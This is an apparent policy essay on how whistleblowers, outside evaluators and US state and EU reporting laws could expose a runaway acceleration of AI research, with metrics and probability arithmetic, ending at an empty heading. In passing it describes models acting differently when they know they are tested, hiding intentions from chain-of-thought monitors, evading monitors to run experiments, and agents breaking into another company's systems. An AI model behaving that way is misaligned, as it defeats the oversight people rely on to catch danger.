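Other insiders warned the public in their own names. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) quotes him as saying that his concern came from seeing first-hand how fast the systems were improving. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a senior colleague publicly agreed with him.

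On 14 September Daniel Selsam, a researcher still at OpenAI, published a *Personal Statement on AI Risk*. He wrote that AI had sped up coding dramatically, but that he saw no clear trend yet in other parts of research, such as interpreting ambiguous experiments or deciding what to scale up. He went public about a different problem, which he thought the debate had missed. Models increasingly know when people are testing them, so they will behave well in tests whatever they would do when nobody could stop them. Selsam thinks today's models may already be the most capable ones whose good behaviour in tests is evidence of how they would behave elsewhere. If so, a holder who waits for more evidence may get less reliable results that will probably look reassuring.

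Selsam argued from general reasoning and from recent attacks by groups of AI agents, so he could make his case without publishing OpenAI's private data. That is an advantage for an employee under a confidentiality agreement, but it meant his statement gave outsiders an expert's argument and few new facts to check.

The public risk estimates of Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, show how hard such statements can be to interpret. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, reports that in a public lecture two months later he gave maybe a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI would leave people dead,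 enslaved or unable to live normally because of collateral damage. The two estimates are of different events, so a listener could not tell from them how much his view had changed. Nor could a listener tell whether anything he had seen as a board member had changed it. Christiano says the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

### How governments and rivals responded

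Around 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on frontier developers to slow down. Surprisingly, rival leaders Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed him (Wright, 2026, *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns*).

Governments were hostile to an AI slowdown. President Trump rejected the idea within two days (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He soon added that the only guardrail America needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering", according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), a republished Fortune story. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese state media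 saw an attempt to contain China, and that European governments said halting AI was not an option.

These governments mostly rejected a policy and said much less about whether AI research was speeding up. Amodei's call was also easy for Beijing to dismiss. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026) describes him as urging America to curb China's AI capabilities. A holder who wants several governments to take its evidence seriously would do better to publish the finding separately from any demand that favours one of them.

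Public alarm may also bring a company unwanted attention. In June, the Trump administration forced Anthropic to cut off access to one of its most advanced models, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Nothing suggests that Anthropic's post about acceleration caused this. But the Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* quotes an administration official who thought companies that warn their products might destroy the world should expect the government to get involved.

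American politics shifted further over the following months. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards, citing "multiple whistleblower accounts" and that summer's incidents involving AI agents. By early December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). One, the SAFE AI Act, would let a federal body limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. A White House group called the SI Force had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

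Public warnings probably helped, but so did other things. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and politicians could grasp such attacks more easily than a chart of research productivity. Even a receptive Congress is slow compared with an intelligence explosion. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, though the government could order emergency halts almost immediately. Since laws take years to write and enforce, this delay is a good argument for telling the public before the evidence is conclusive.

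### Were the warnings marketing?

Anthropic published its June post days after filing confidentially for a public sale of shares, and soon after investors had valued it at close to $1 trillion. Seeming close to building self-improving AI makes a company an exciting investment, and worrying about it in public also makes the company look responsible. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not believe Anthropic was genuinely calling for a slowdown and thought Amodei wanted to "keep going full speed ahead". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, complained that the big AI companies were all jumping on a "hype train". Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about whether it had overstated its models' abilities.

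Critics treated OpenAI's warnings similarly. The programmer Willison (2026) joked that self-improvement was the company's "new AGI" (artificial general intelligence, the industry's older goal). Wilkins asked why anyone who believed what Christiano said would keep helping to run an AI company. In his September statement, Christiano answered that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it rose to the occasion. That is a coherent reason to stay, but someone who simply wanted the job could also give it.

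Some warnings were expensive for the people or companies that made them. Coxon gave up his job, and Kokotajlo had been willing to lose a fortune. OpenAI decided to delay its share sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). This suggests that the company wasn't trying to profit from hype, although it could have had other reasons for the delay.

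A warning from someone with a motive to exaggerate is weaker evidence, but it may still be true. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's research is accelerating dangerously. She expects the company to raise an alarm 90% of the time if it is, and 60% of the time if it isn't, because alarm attracts investors. The alarm should then raise her estimate only to 60%. If an independent evaluator would also warn 90% of the time when the danger is real, but only 10% of the time when it isn't, the same warning from the evaluator should raise her estimate to 90%.

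Axios' *Behind the Curtain* took a similar view of an earlier document in which Anthropic promised to publish how much AI was speeding up its work. Axios called the document "a positioning play" but thought that didn't make what Anthropic was admitting any less real. Giansiracusa also questioned the evidence itself, arguing that a rise in AI-written code suggests a helpful tool and not "a great leap". Only better data can answer that objection. METR, which is outside the company, later found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in a year, which partly answers it.

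If AI companies' claims are suspect because of self-interest, that strengthens the case for letting independent holders of the evidence, such as evaluators, speak. A company chooses which figures to publish, and it has reasons to exaggerate but also to understate, because alarming results could bring regulation or frighten customers. If evaluators have to stay silent, the public hears mostly from companies, whose claims it has the most reason to distrust.

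### Publishing almost everything

A more radical proposal would have each frontier developer publish nearly all of its research, including which experiments it ran, what they found, how it divided its computing power and what its unreleased models could do. A holder would then have almost no confidences to break. Companies could no longer pick the figures that suited them, and thousands of outside researchers could look for mistakes in the analysis or dangers the developer had missed. The public would no longer depend on a single employee or small evaluator to notice an intelligence explosion in time.

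The most obvious drawback of openness is that it could speed up the research it was supposed to expose. If one developer found a way to run its experiments with half the computing power and published it, every competitor could soon use the method. Companies would also have less reason to pay for research that their rivals could copy for free. That might slow progress, but it would also give them a strong motive to evade the disclosure rule. A government could enforce the rule only on companies within its reach, so developers elsewhere could use the published research without disclosing their own.

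Some secrecy also protects safety work. Pachocki explains that OpenAI hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, its first public reasoning model, mainly to avoid pressure to supervise that reasoning. If customers could read it, the company might feel obliged to train the model to make it presentable, and the model could learn to keep its bad intentions out of the text that monitors read. Publishing the details of those monitors could help hackers and the models themselves evade them. Selsam expects future models to read the safety protocols that apply to them.

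Developers could avoid many of these problems by publishing their results on a fixed schedule and keeping their methods private. Results and methods are hard to separate, however, because a result can hint at the method behind it. If an outside body, rather than Anthropic, had decided what to redact from METR's study, readers would have had less reason to suspect that the company was protecting itself.

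## Warning through channels the law already provides

If the law specified in advance which reports a confidentiality promise cannot prevent, a holder would not have to choose between keeping a promise and giving a warning. Reporting under such a law would betray nobody, because the company would have known about the exception when it shared the data. The company would also have less reason to punish an evaluator for a report that any other evaluator would have had to make. California eventually passed a law like this for therapists whose patients make threats.

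Three American states and the European Union now require AI developers to report certain dangers to officials. These laws mainly cover accidents, so they are poorly suited to reporting research that speeds up without hurting anyone.

### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. New York's RAISE Act, which the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449* rewrote, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (usually called SB 315) use almost the same definitions. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations does. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers can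 comply.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| What counts as an incident | Catastrophic harm; death or injury after theft of, or tampering with, a model or loss of control over it; dangerous deception of the developer by a model | As in California | As in California | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights |
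| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours, as in New York | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
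| Who else may see the report | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other government bodies | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Officials under a duty of confidentiality |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; annual audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

All three states require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that California's attorney general or emergency office may share incident reports, but that the reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. The other two states also keep the reports from the public. Each state will produce an annual report with anonymised figures, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in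 Illinois.

The states define a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

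Most of the incidents that developers must report therefore involve harm that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California's legislators had hoped for earlier warnings. They wrote in the preamble to SB 53 that prompt reporting would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". But a new capability is not an incident under the law until a model misuses it or someone gets hurt.

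The penalties are also small. All three states cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold and far less for the largest companies. New York and Illinois can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

The duty most relevant to acceleration covers companies' use of their own models. SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. New York and Illinois have the same requirement, but the state must agree to any schedule other than every three months.

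Officials could learn of a dangerous acceleration from these summaries before anyone else outside the company noticed it. But the developer decides what to assess, writes the summary itself, and does not have to include an outside evaluator's opinion. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, lawmakers made the summaries confidential while the bill was being considered. Only officials with a specific need to know may read them.

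California may also have made it hard for those officials to warn anyone else. The clause that lets them send reports to the governor or the federal government lists incident reports and employees' reports, but not the summaries. New York's legislature expressly allowed its office to share summaries with other government bodies, so an official there would have clearer authority than one in California to tell the federal government about an alarming summary.

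The state laws also make a company's own promises enforceable. Large developers must publish a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities require which safeguards, and can be fined for not following it. If a company's framework promises safeguards once research reaches a certain speed, failing to add them at that point would be illegal. A rival whose framework made no such promise would not violate this requirement by going without them. A company may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

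### Which insiders the law protects

Whistleblower protection in these laws covers more than incident reporting does, because an employee does not have to wait for an accident. Under SB 53 she needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. She may then tell the attorney general, a federal authority, her superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate. The company may not punish her for this or use a contract to stop her. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

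Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. They must send the employee monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, they must tell directors and officers about the reports, except any director or officer accused of wrongdoing.

The list of protected recipients omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the incident reports and the summaries of internal risk. Illinois's list includes that state's emergency agency. Neither state's AI law protects an employee who goes to a journalist.

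SB 53's new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who plans how the company uses its computing power might see an acceleration most clearly but not be covered. California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a breach of the law. In Illinois she would have broader protection, because the state's general Whistleblower Act covers any employee who in good faith tells a government agency about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken.

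The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has no whistleblower section. New York's general labour law partly makes up for this by protecting workers, including some individual contractors, who tell a public body about a substantial and specific danger.

Outside evaluators get much less protection. California's lawmakers removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections before passing it, according to the same legislative analysis. Another Illinois bill counted contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers as employees if they worked on critical risks, but the act that became law does not. METR's researchers work for METR, which accepts no money from AI companies, so they would have trouble claiming to be a developer's employees or even its contractors. None of the three AI laws would stop a developer from enforcing a non-disclosure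 agreement against them.

Illinois allows companies to restrict the auditors it requires them to hire. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the state as the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Starting in 2028, auditors will check each year whether a large developer has followed its framework and the state's rules. They may see unredacted documents, but the developer may bind them to confidentiality, forbid them to take notes, and require them to read the documents on its premises. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the audit report and sends the same copy to the state. An auditor who found an emergency would have no explicit right to report it without going through the developer.

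The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 might also help an evaluator. It protects any individual from liability under trade-secrets law for confidentially revealing a secret to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of the law. Senator Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further by covering dangers that break no law. It would protect contractors as well as employees, let them report to recipients including regulators and members of Congress, and prevent companies from using contracts to remove these rights. An evaluator from a separate nonprofit might still not qualify, so Congress would do well to name evaluators explicitly.

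European law is the most generous to whistleblowers. The EU's AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, and the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The directive protects a company's staff, its contractors and people who work for its suppliers. It also overrides a non-disclosure agreement if the person had reasonable grounds to think that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. As in a tiered warning, whistleblowers may go public if the authorities do not act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. All this depends on a breach of EU law, so an American evaluator of an American company might not be able to rely on it.

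Anyone with unpublished data about a listed company, such as Meta, must also follow insider-trading law, which restricts trading on market-moving information and tipping off others who might trade.

### When research doubles in speed and nobody gets hurt

Suppose an evaluator who has signed a non-disclosure agreement finds that a developer's research has doubled in speed over two quarters. No model has escaped, deceived anyone or caused an injury, and the developer thinks the change is harmless.

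Nobody has to report evidence of AI acceleration as an incident. It meets none of the states' definitions of an incident, and the EU's definition also requires harm. The reporting duties fall on developers, not evaluators.

The developer might have to mention the doubling in its next summary of internal risk, but only if its assessment of catastrophic risk covers it. A company that considers faster research harmless could leave it out. Even a conscientious company might have sent its last summary the day before the evaluator reached her conclusion. If the speed of research kept doubling every two quarters, it would be about 2.8 times its original speed by the time the next summary was due.

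An employee on the company's risk team could probably report the doubling safely if she could connect it to a specific catastrophe. For instance, she might show that the company's monitoring could no longer keep up with its research agents, so one of them might escape and do enormous damage. Without such a connection, a court might decide that she had reported impressive productivity rather than a "specific and substantial danger".

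The evaluator has no comparable protection. The trade-secrets law would help her only if she suspected that the company had broken the law. The company might have done so by ignoring a threshold in its own framework or misleading the public about catastrophic risk, which all three states forbid. But the states excuse statements made reasonably and in good faith. If the company has been honest and followed its rules, no law clearly requires anyone to report the doubling, and none clearly protects the evaluator if she does. A court might refuse to enforce her agreement on public policy grounds, but she would learn that only after the company had sued her.

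The answer could change if a research agent had hidden its activity from the company's monitors to run more experiments. If the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer would have to report it within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York or Illinois. The evaluator could also report it herself, since all three states must accept incident reports from the public. But officials do not have to read those reports, and the AI laws do not protect an evaluator who sends one. Authorities might therefore learn of a fairly small deception within days but never learn of a doubling in research speed.

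### Do the laws overlook acceleration?

Chan and colleagues argued in September 2026 that existing reporting rules either cover internal AI research inadequately or do not name the indicators that companies must report. They are right about the indicators, since none of the three state laws specifies a measure of how fast research is going or how much of it AI does. Charnock and colleagues reach the same conclusion about SB 53 and the European code. The code requires developers to describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models, but does not specify how detailed the description must be.

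The first half needs qualifying. Chan and colleagues cite the 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act, which later amendments replaced. The current text requires quarterly summaries of internal risk, as do the laws in California and Illinois, so all three states cover internal use to some extent. The EU's AI Act mainly concerns models that companies place on the European market, and it is unclear how far it applies to a model that a company keeps for its own research.

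Legislators could close much of this gap by specifying which figures must be reported. Chan and colleagues suggest the share of research contributions that AI produces and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. Charnock and colleagues would also ask how long models work without human steering and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A law could require such figures every month without setting a threshold for alarm. Regulators would then at least have a record to compare with an evaluator's warning.

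A list of indicators can go out of date, which is a reason to let regulators revise it. Charnock and colleagues point out that two of the tests they recommend for measuring AI's research ability may soon be too easy for the best models. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the state law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers, but it isn't required to do so for the definition of an incident. In New York and Illinois, the responsible officials can recommend changes to any part of their state's act, but their first reports are not due until 2028 and 2029.

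Chan and colleagues also propose placing independent auditors or supervisors inside some AI companies, as American regulators do at nuclear plants and large banks. This would solve the evaluator's problem more directly, because a government inspector would not need the developer's permission to tell the government what she had seen.

### Washington and the state laws

The federal government has so far preferred voluntary cooperation. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It sets up a classified process for testing how good AI models are at hacking, and the director of the NSA decides which are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order does not address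 AI research or require any reports. A model that was excellent at research but mediocre at hacking would not qualify, and a company could use any model internally for months before the 30 days began.

The order does not mention state laws either, but other federal proposals threaten them. The National Law Review recounts that Trump signed an order against state regulation of AI in December 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days later. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since then, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can abolish them.

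Congress can weaken these channels by overriding state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill from June by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would override state laws "related to AI development" for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That wording could suspend much of what California, New York and Illinois require. Unless Congress replaced those requirements with equivalent ones, employees could lose their new protections and officials could lose the quarterly summaries just as research was accelerating.

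A federal replacement could also be an improvement. All three states plan to let developers comply with equivalent federal incident rules instead of state ones, and a single national recipient could compare figures from every developer. But a federal system would concentrate the evidence in a government that might prefer to keep it secret. New York guards against this by requiring developers that report to the federal government to send the state a copy at the same time. California's law is more vulnerable because it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. A contract that required secrecy might be enough to keep a report from the state.

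Evaluators can partly protect themselves without waiting for legislators. Before seeing any data, an evaluator could insist on a contract clause that lets it report a dangerous acceleration to named officials, including some outside the federal executive. The clause would probably survive the pre-emption of state AI laws, and a developer that had signed it could hardly call the report a breach of confidence. A small evaluator might not have the bargaining power to get such a clause, but several evaluators insisting on the same wording might.

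## Whether the data can show runaway progress

A holder who is free to report a dangerous acceleration still has to recognise one. An intelligence explosion might begin with research that keeps getting faster, without anything as obvious as an escaped model. The holder would have to distinguish this from a good year, a large delivery of chips or a single improvement in training methods. Even a doubled pace is not an explosion if it stays there. The holder needs to know whether AI caused the speed-up and whether the faster research is producing AI that speeds up research further.

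### When progress would feed on itself

Economists summarise the feedback loop with the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is roughly how many times software quality doubles, in the long run, when research effort doubles once. Suppose AI has taken over all AI research and the supply of chips is fixed. If the software becomes twice as good, the same chips can do twice as much research. When *r* is exactly 1, the extra effort just makes up for ideas becoming harder to find, and each doubling takes as long as the last. When *r* is below 1, the doublings take longer and longer. When it is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last.

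Chan and colleagues write this as dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ in their September paper on the intelligence explosion. Here A is software quality, E is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. After full automation, E grows in proportion to A, so the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). That rate rises as the software improves only if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r*, or λ/β, is above 1.

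The estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and got central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. λ averaged 1.40 and β averaged 1.01. With those values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the previous one. If the first takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half, and what would take a year at today's pace then takes about five weeks.

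Most of that increase would come late. On the same figures, the pace would only slightly more than double in the first ten and a half months after full automation, then reach ten times its starting level in less than seven more months. A holder watching the first three doublings would see fast progress, but nothing that looked like a tenfold increase.

The estimates are uncertain, and for two of the three subfields the 90% range for *r* extends below 1, where progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting paper authors, and their data come from years when computing power was also growing quickly. Some of the gains they credit to software may have depended on that growth, which would make the true *r* lower. But most such estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, which would make the true *r* higher.

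A shortage of computing power could prevent an explosion even if *r* is above 1. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a million AI researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do, because a small experiment may reveal little about what works in a huge model, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones.

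### What each metric can show

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking that automation. Eight of them relate to how much research AI does or how fast the research goes.

| Metric | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI research skills | Whether models could take over research tasks; gives the earliest notice | Test tasks are tidier than real research, and good models soon reach the top score |
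| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the results | Results depend on which people and tasks the trial uses |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | The pace of progress itself | Better data or larger training runs can also cause the gain |
| Staff surveys | Where researchers think AI helps them | People misjudge their own speed |
| How researchers spend their time | A shift from doing research to directing and checking AI | Company priorities may have changed, and time is not output |
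| Number of researchers | Whether a company needs fewer people | People may become more valuable until automation is complete |
| How a company divides its computing power | Whether AI used internally is growing faster than AI sold to customers | Customer demand and efficiency gains also change the split |
| Computing power as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | Bigger training runs and dearer chips raise it too |

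The other six mostly concern how much authority AI has and how well people supervise it. They can't measure speed, but they could help a holder judge whether a speed-up was dangerous. If AI was making more of a company's important decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, a modest acceleration might be more alarming than a large one under tight control.

Many of these metrics record automation only after it has happened. Measures of the models' abilities also lag, because, as METR (2026) points out, an acceleration in capabilities shows up only once a model has them. Tests of research skills give more notice, but models are nearing the limits of what these tests can measure. Anthropic cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours on a task, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues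 (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these skills were becoming harder to measure even as they improved.

### Who does the work and how fast it goes

The two best-known company figures concern automation. Anthropic reports that the share of its research work that AI does with little supervision rose from 1% to 26%. If a project used to take 100 days and AI now does 26 of those days' work instantly, the project takes 74 days, so research is about 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be much larger if AI also helps people with the remaining work, but there may be hardly any gain if AI does its share slowly or needs a lot of correction.

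By the same arithmetic, automating the last few tasks has a large effect on speed. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, the project would take ten days. At 95% it would take five, so a rise of five percentage points would double the speed. Chan and colleagues warned in March that one remaining human task, such as setting the direction of research, could hold back an otherwise automated company. The company's automation metrics would be high while its work had sped up only a little, and they would barely rise when AI took over the last task and the pace increased sharply.

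OpenAI reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, this means agents run for 24.8 hours for each eight-hour day a person works, counting all the agents that run at once and any helpers they start. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. AI use has grown rapidly, but the figure measures only running time.

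OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such figures because research has many possible bottlenecks. The number of experiments per researcher was at its highest since the company began counting in January 2025, but its computing power had also grown significantly over that period. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what its agents produced.

### Were Anthropic's staff four times as productive?

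A measure of how much faster people work should come closer to the speed of progress. Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average, which started a dispute about what such a number implies. Anthropic played down the estimate, saying the gain would have to be roughly ten times larger to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disagreed. It guessed that progress would double once researchers worked about five times as fast, and interpreted another group's forecasting model as implying about eight times. On either figure, a true fourfold gain would have put Anthropic much closer to doubling its pace than the company suggested. It also said that the claim, had it been right, would have been a reason to expect powerful AI far sooner.

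The data are hard to interpret partly because people can mean different things by productivity. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Someone who uses AI to finish three minor tasks in the time of one has tripled her speed, but without AI she might not have chosen to do the other two. METR also had tentative reasons to doubt such high answers.

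Company surveys can be even weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and thought it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could do all the research.

Controlled experiments would normally be the remedy, but they are getting harder to run. METR (2026) timed software developers with and without AI, and found that a growing number refused to take part because they did not want to work without it. If the people who benefit most stay away, the experiment will underestimate the benefit. Some developers who did take part ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

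Researchers can also infer productivity gains from output. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's report that its engineers were adding eight times as much code as before to calculate that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

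Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how a large gain in labour can produce a much smaller gain in progress. Better algorithms require both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement rises with the square root of labour, so researchers who work four times as fast improve algorithms only twice as fast. Progress also comes from larger training runs, and faster researchers do not make those runs grow faster. If algorithms account for half of progress, doubling their rate of improvement makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast.

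Cotra estimates that researchers would have to work roughly four to nine times as fast to double overall progress. She raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a twelvefold gain by then, which is surprisingly close to her estimate. But she calls the estimate very uncertain, and it depends on a simple model and on METR's finding that progress had doubled.

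### One jump, two measured speed-ups

That finding rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. An index like this measures progress more directly than a survey does, but whether it shows runaway progress still depends on how the analyst reads the graph.

The usual method is to fit one straight line to the models before a chosen date and another to those after it, then compare the slopes. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes the results Anthropic got when it did this in April with Mythos Preview as its newest model. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the index rose by 15.5 points a year before the break and 28.8 points a year after it, or 1.86 times as fast. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, the slopes were 15.7 and 67.4, a speed-up of 4.28 times.

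Both figures describe the same jump. Only two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so with the later break, the second line depends almost entirely on one exceptional model. The earlier break spreads that model's gain over a longer period. A holder who reported the larger number would sound much more alarming than a colleague who reported the smaller one from the same data. Neither could have known in April whether the next models would keep up the pace.

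By November METR had more models to analyse, some of them unreleased. It estimated that Anthropic's scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

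Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who saw only public models could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that progress then continued at its old rate. He thinks the unreleased internal models made that argument untenable. If he is right, holders could see that the acceleration was continuing while the public still had good reason to doubt it.

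### The sceptics' case

AI progress may have sped up for reasons other than AI's contribution to research. Epoch AI found in April that three of its four measures of AI capability had accelerated since 2023, but that the best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A good idea from human researchers could account for both the jump and the faster improvement. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. However, it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

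The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear right answers, as Lorica notes. AI companies can train models on such tasks very efficiently, so the models may improve much faster at them than at choosing a research question or interpreting a confusing experiment. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together.

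However, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, which makes it less likely that they read the data to fit their expectations. Cotra argues that faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. If she is right, even a steady pace at twice the old speed would be a sign that AI was becoming more useful to researchers.

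The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, brought experts together to discuss automated AI research and found that new data may not settle their disagreement. Someone who thinks computing power will soon limit progress and someone who expects AI to get round that limit can both accept every figure in METR's report, yet disagree about whether the acceleration will end or is the start of runaway progress.

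What a holder should conclude from the data depends heavily on how likely she thought runaway progress was beforehand. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that it has begun. She watches an indicator, such as two consecutive quarters of rising research speed, that would appear in 80% of cases where it has begun and 10% of cases where it hasn't. Out of 1,000 situations like hers, runaway progress would have begun in 50, and the indicator would appear in 40 of them. It would also appear in 95 of the other 950. If she sees it, the probability of runaway progress is 40 in 135, or about 30%.

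Her new estimate of 30% is six times her original one, but the alarm is still more likely to be false than true. A colleague who started at 1% would now be at about 7%, and one who started at 20% would be at 67%. All three have reasoned correctly from the same evidence. Whether 30% is enough to justify a warning depends on how much harm a false alarm would do compared with silence.

A second indicator with the same accuracy would raise the holder's estimate from 30% to about 77%, but only if its errors were independent of the first one's. Many acceleration metrics would have correlated errors. A large delivery of chips could increase experiment counts, agent running hours and benchmark scores in the same quarter, and a holder who counted these as three separate confirmations would become far too confident.

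### What would settle the matter

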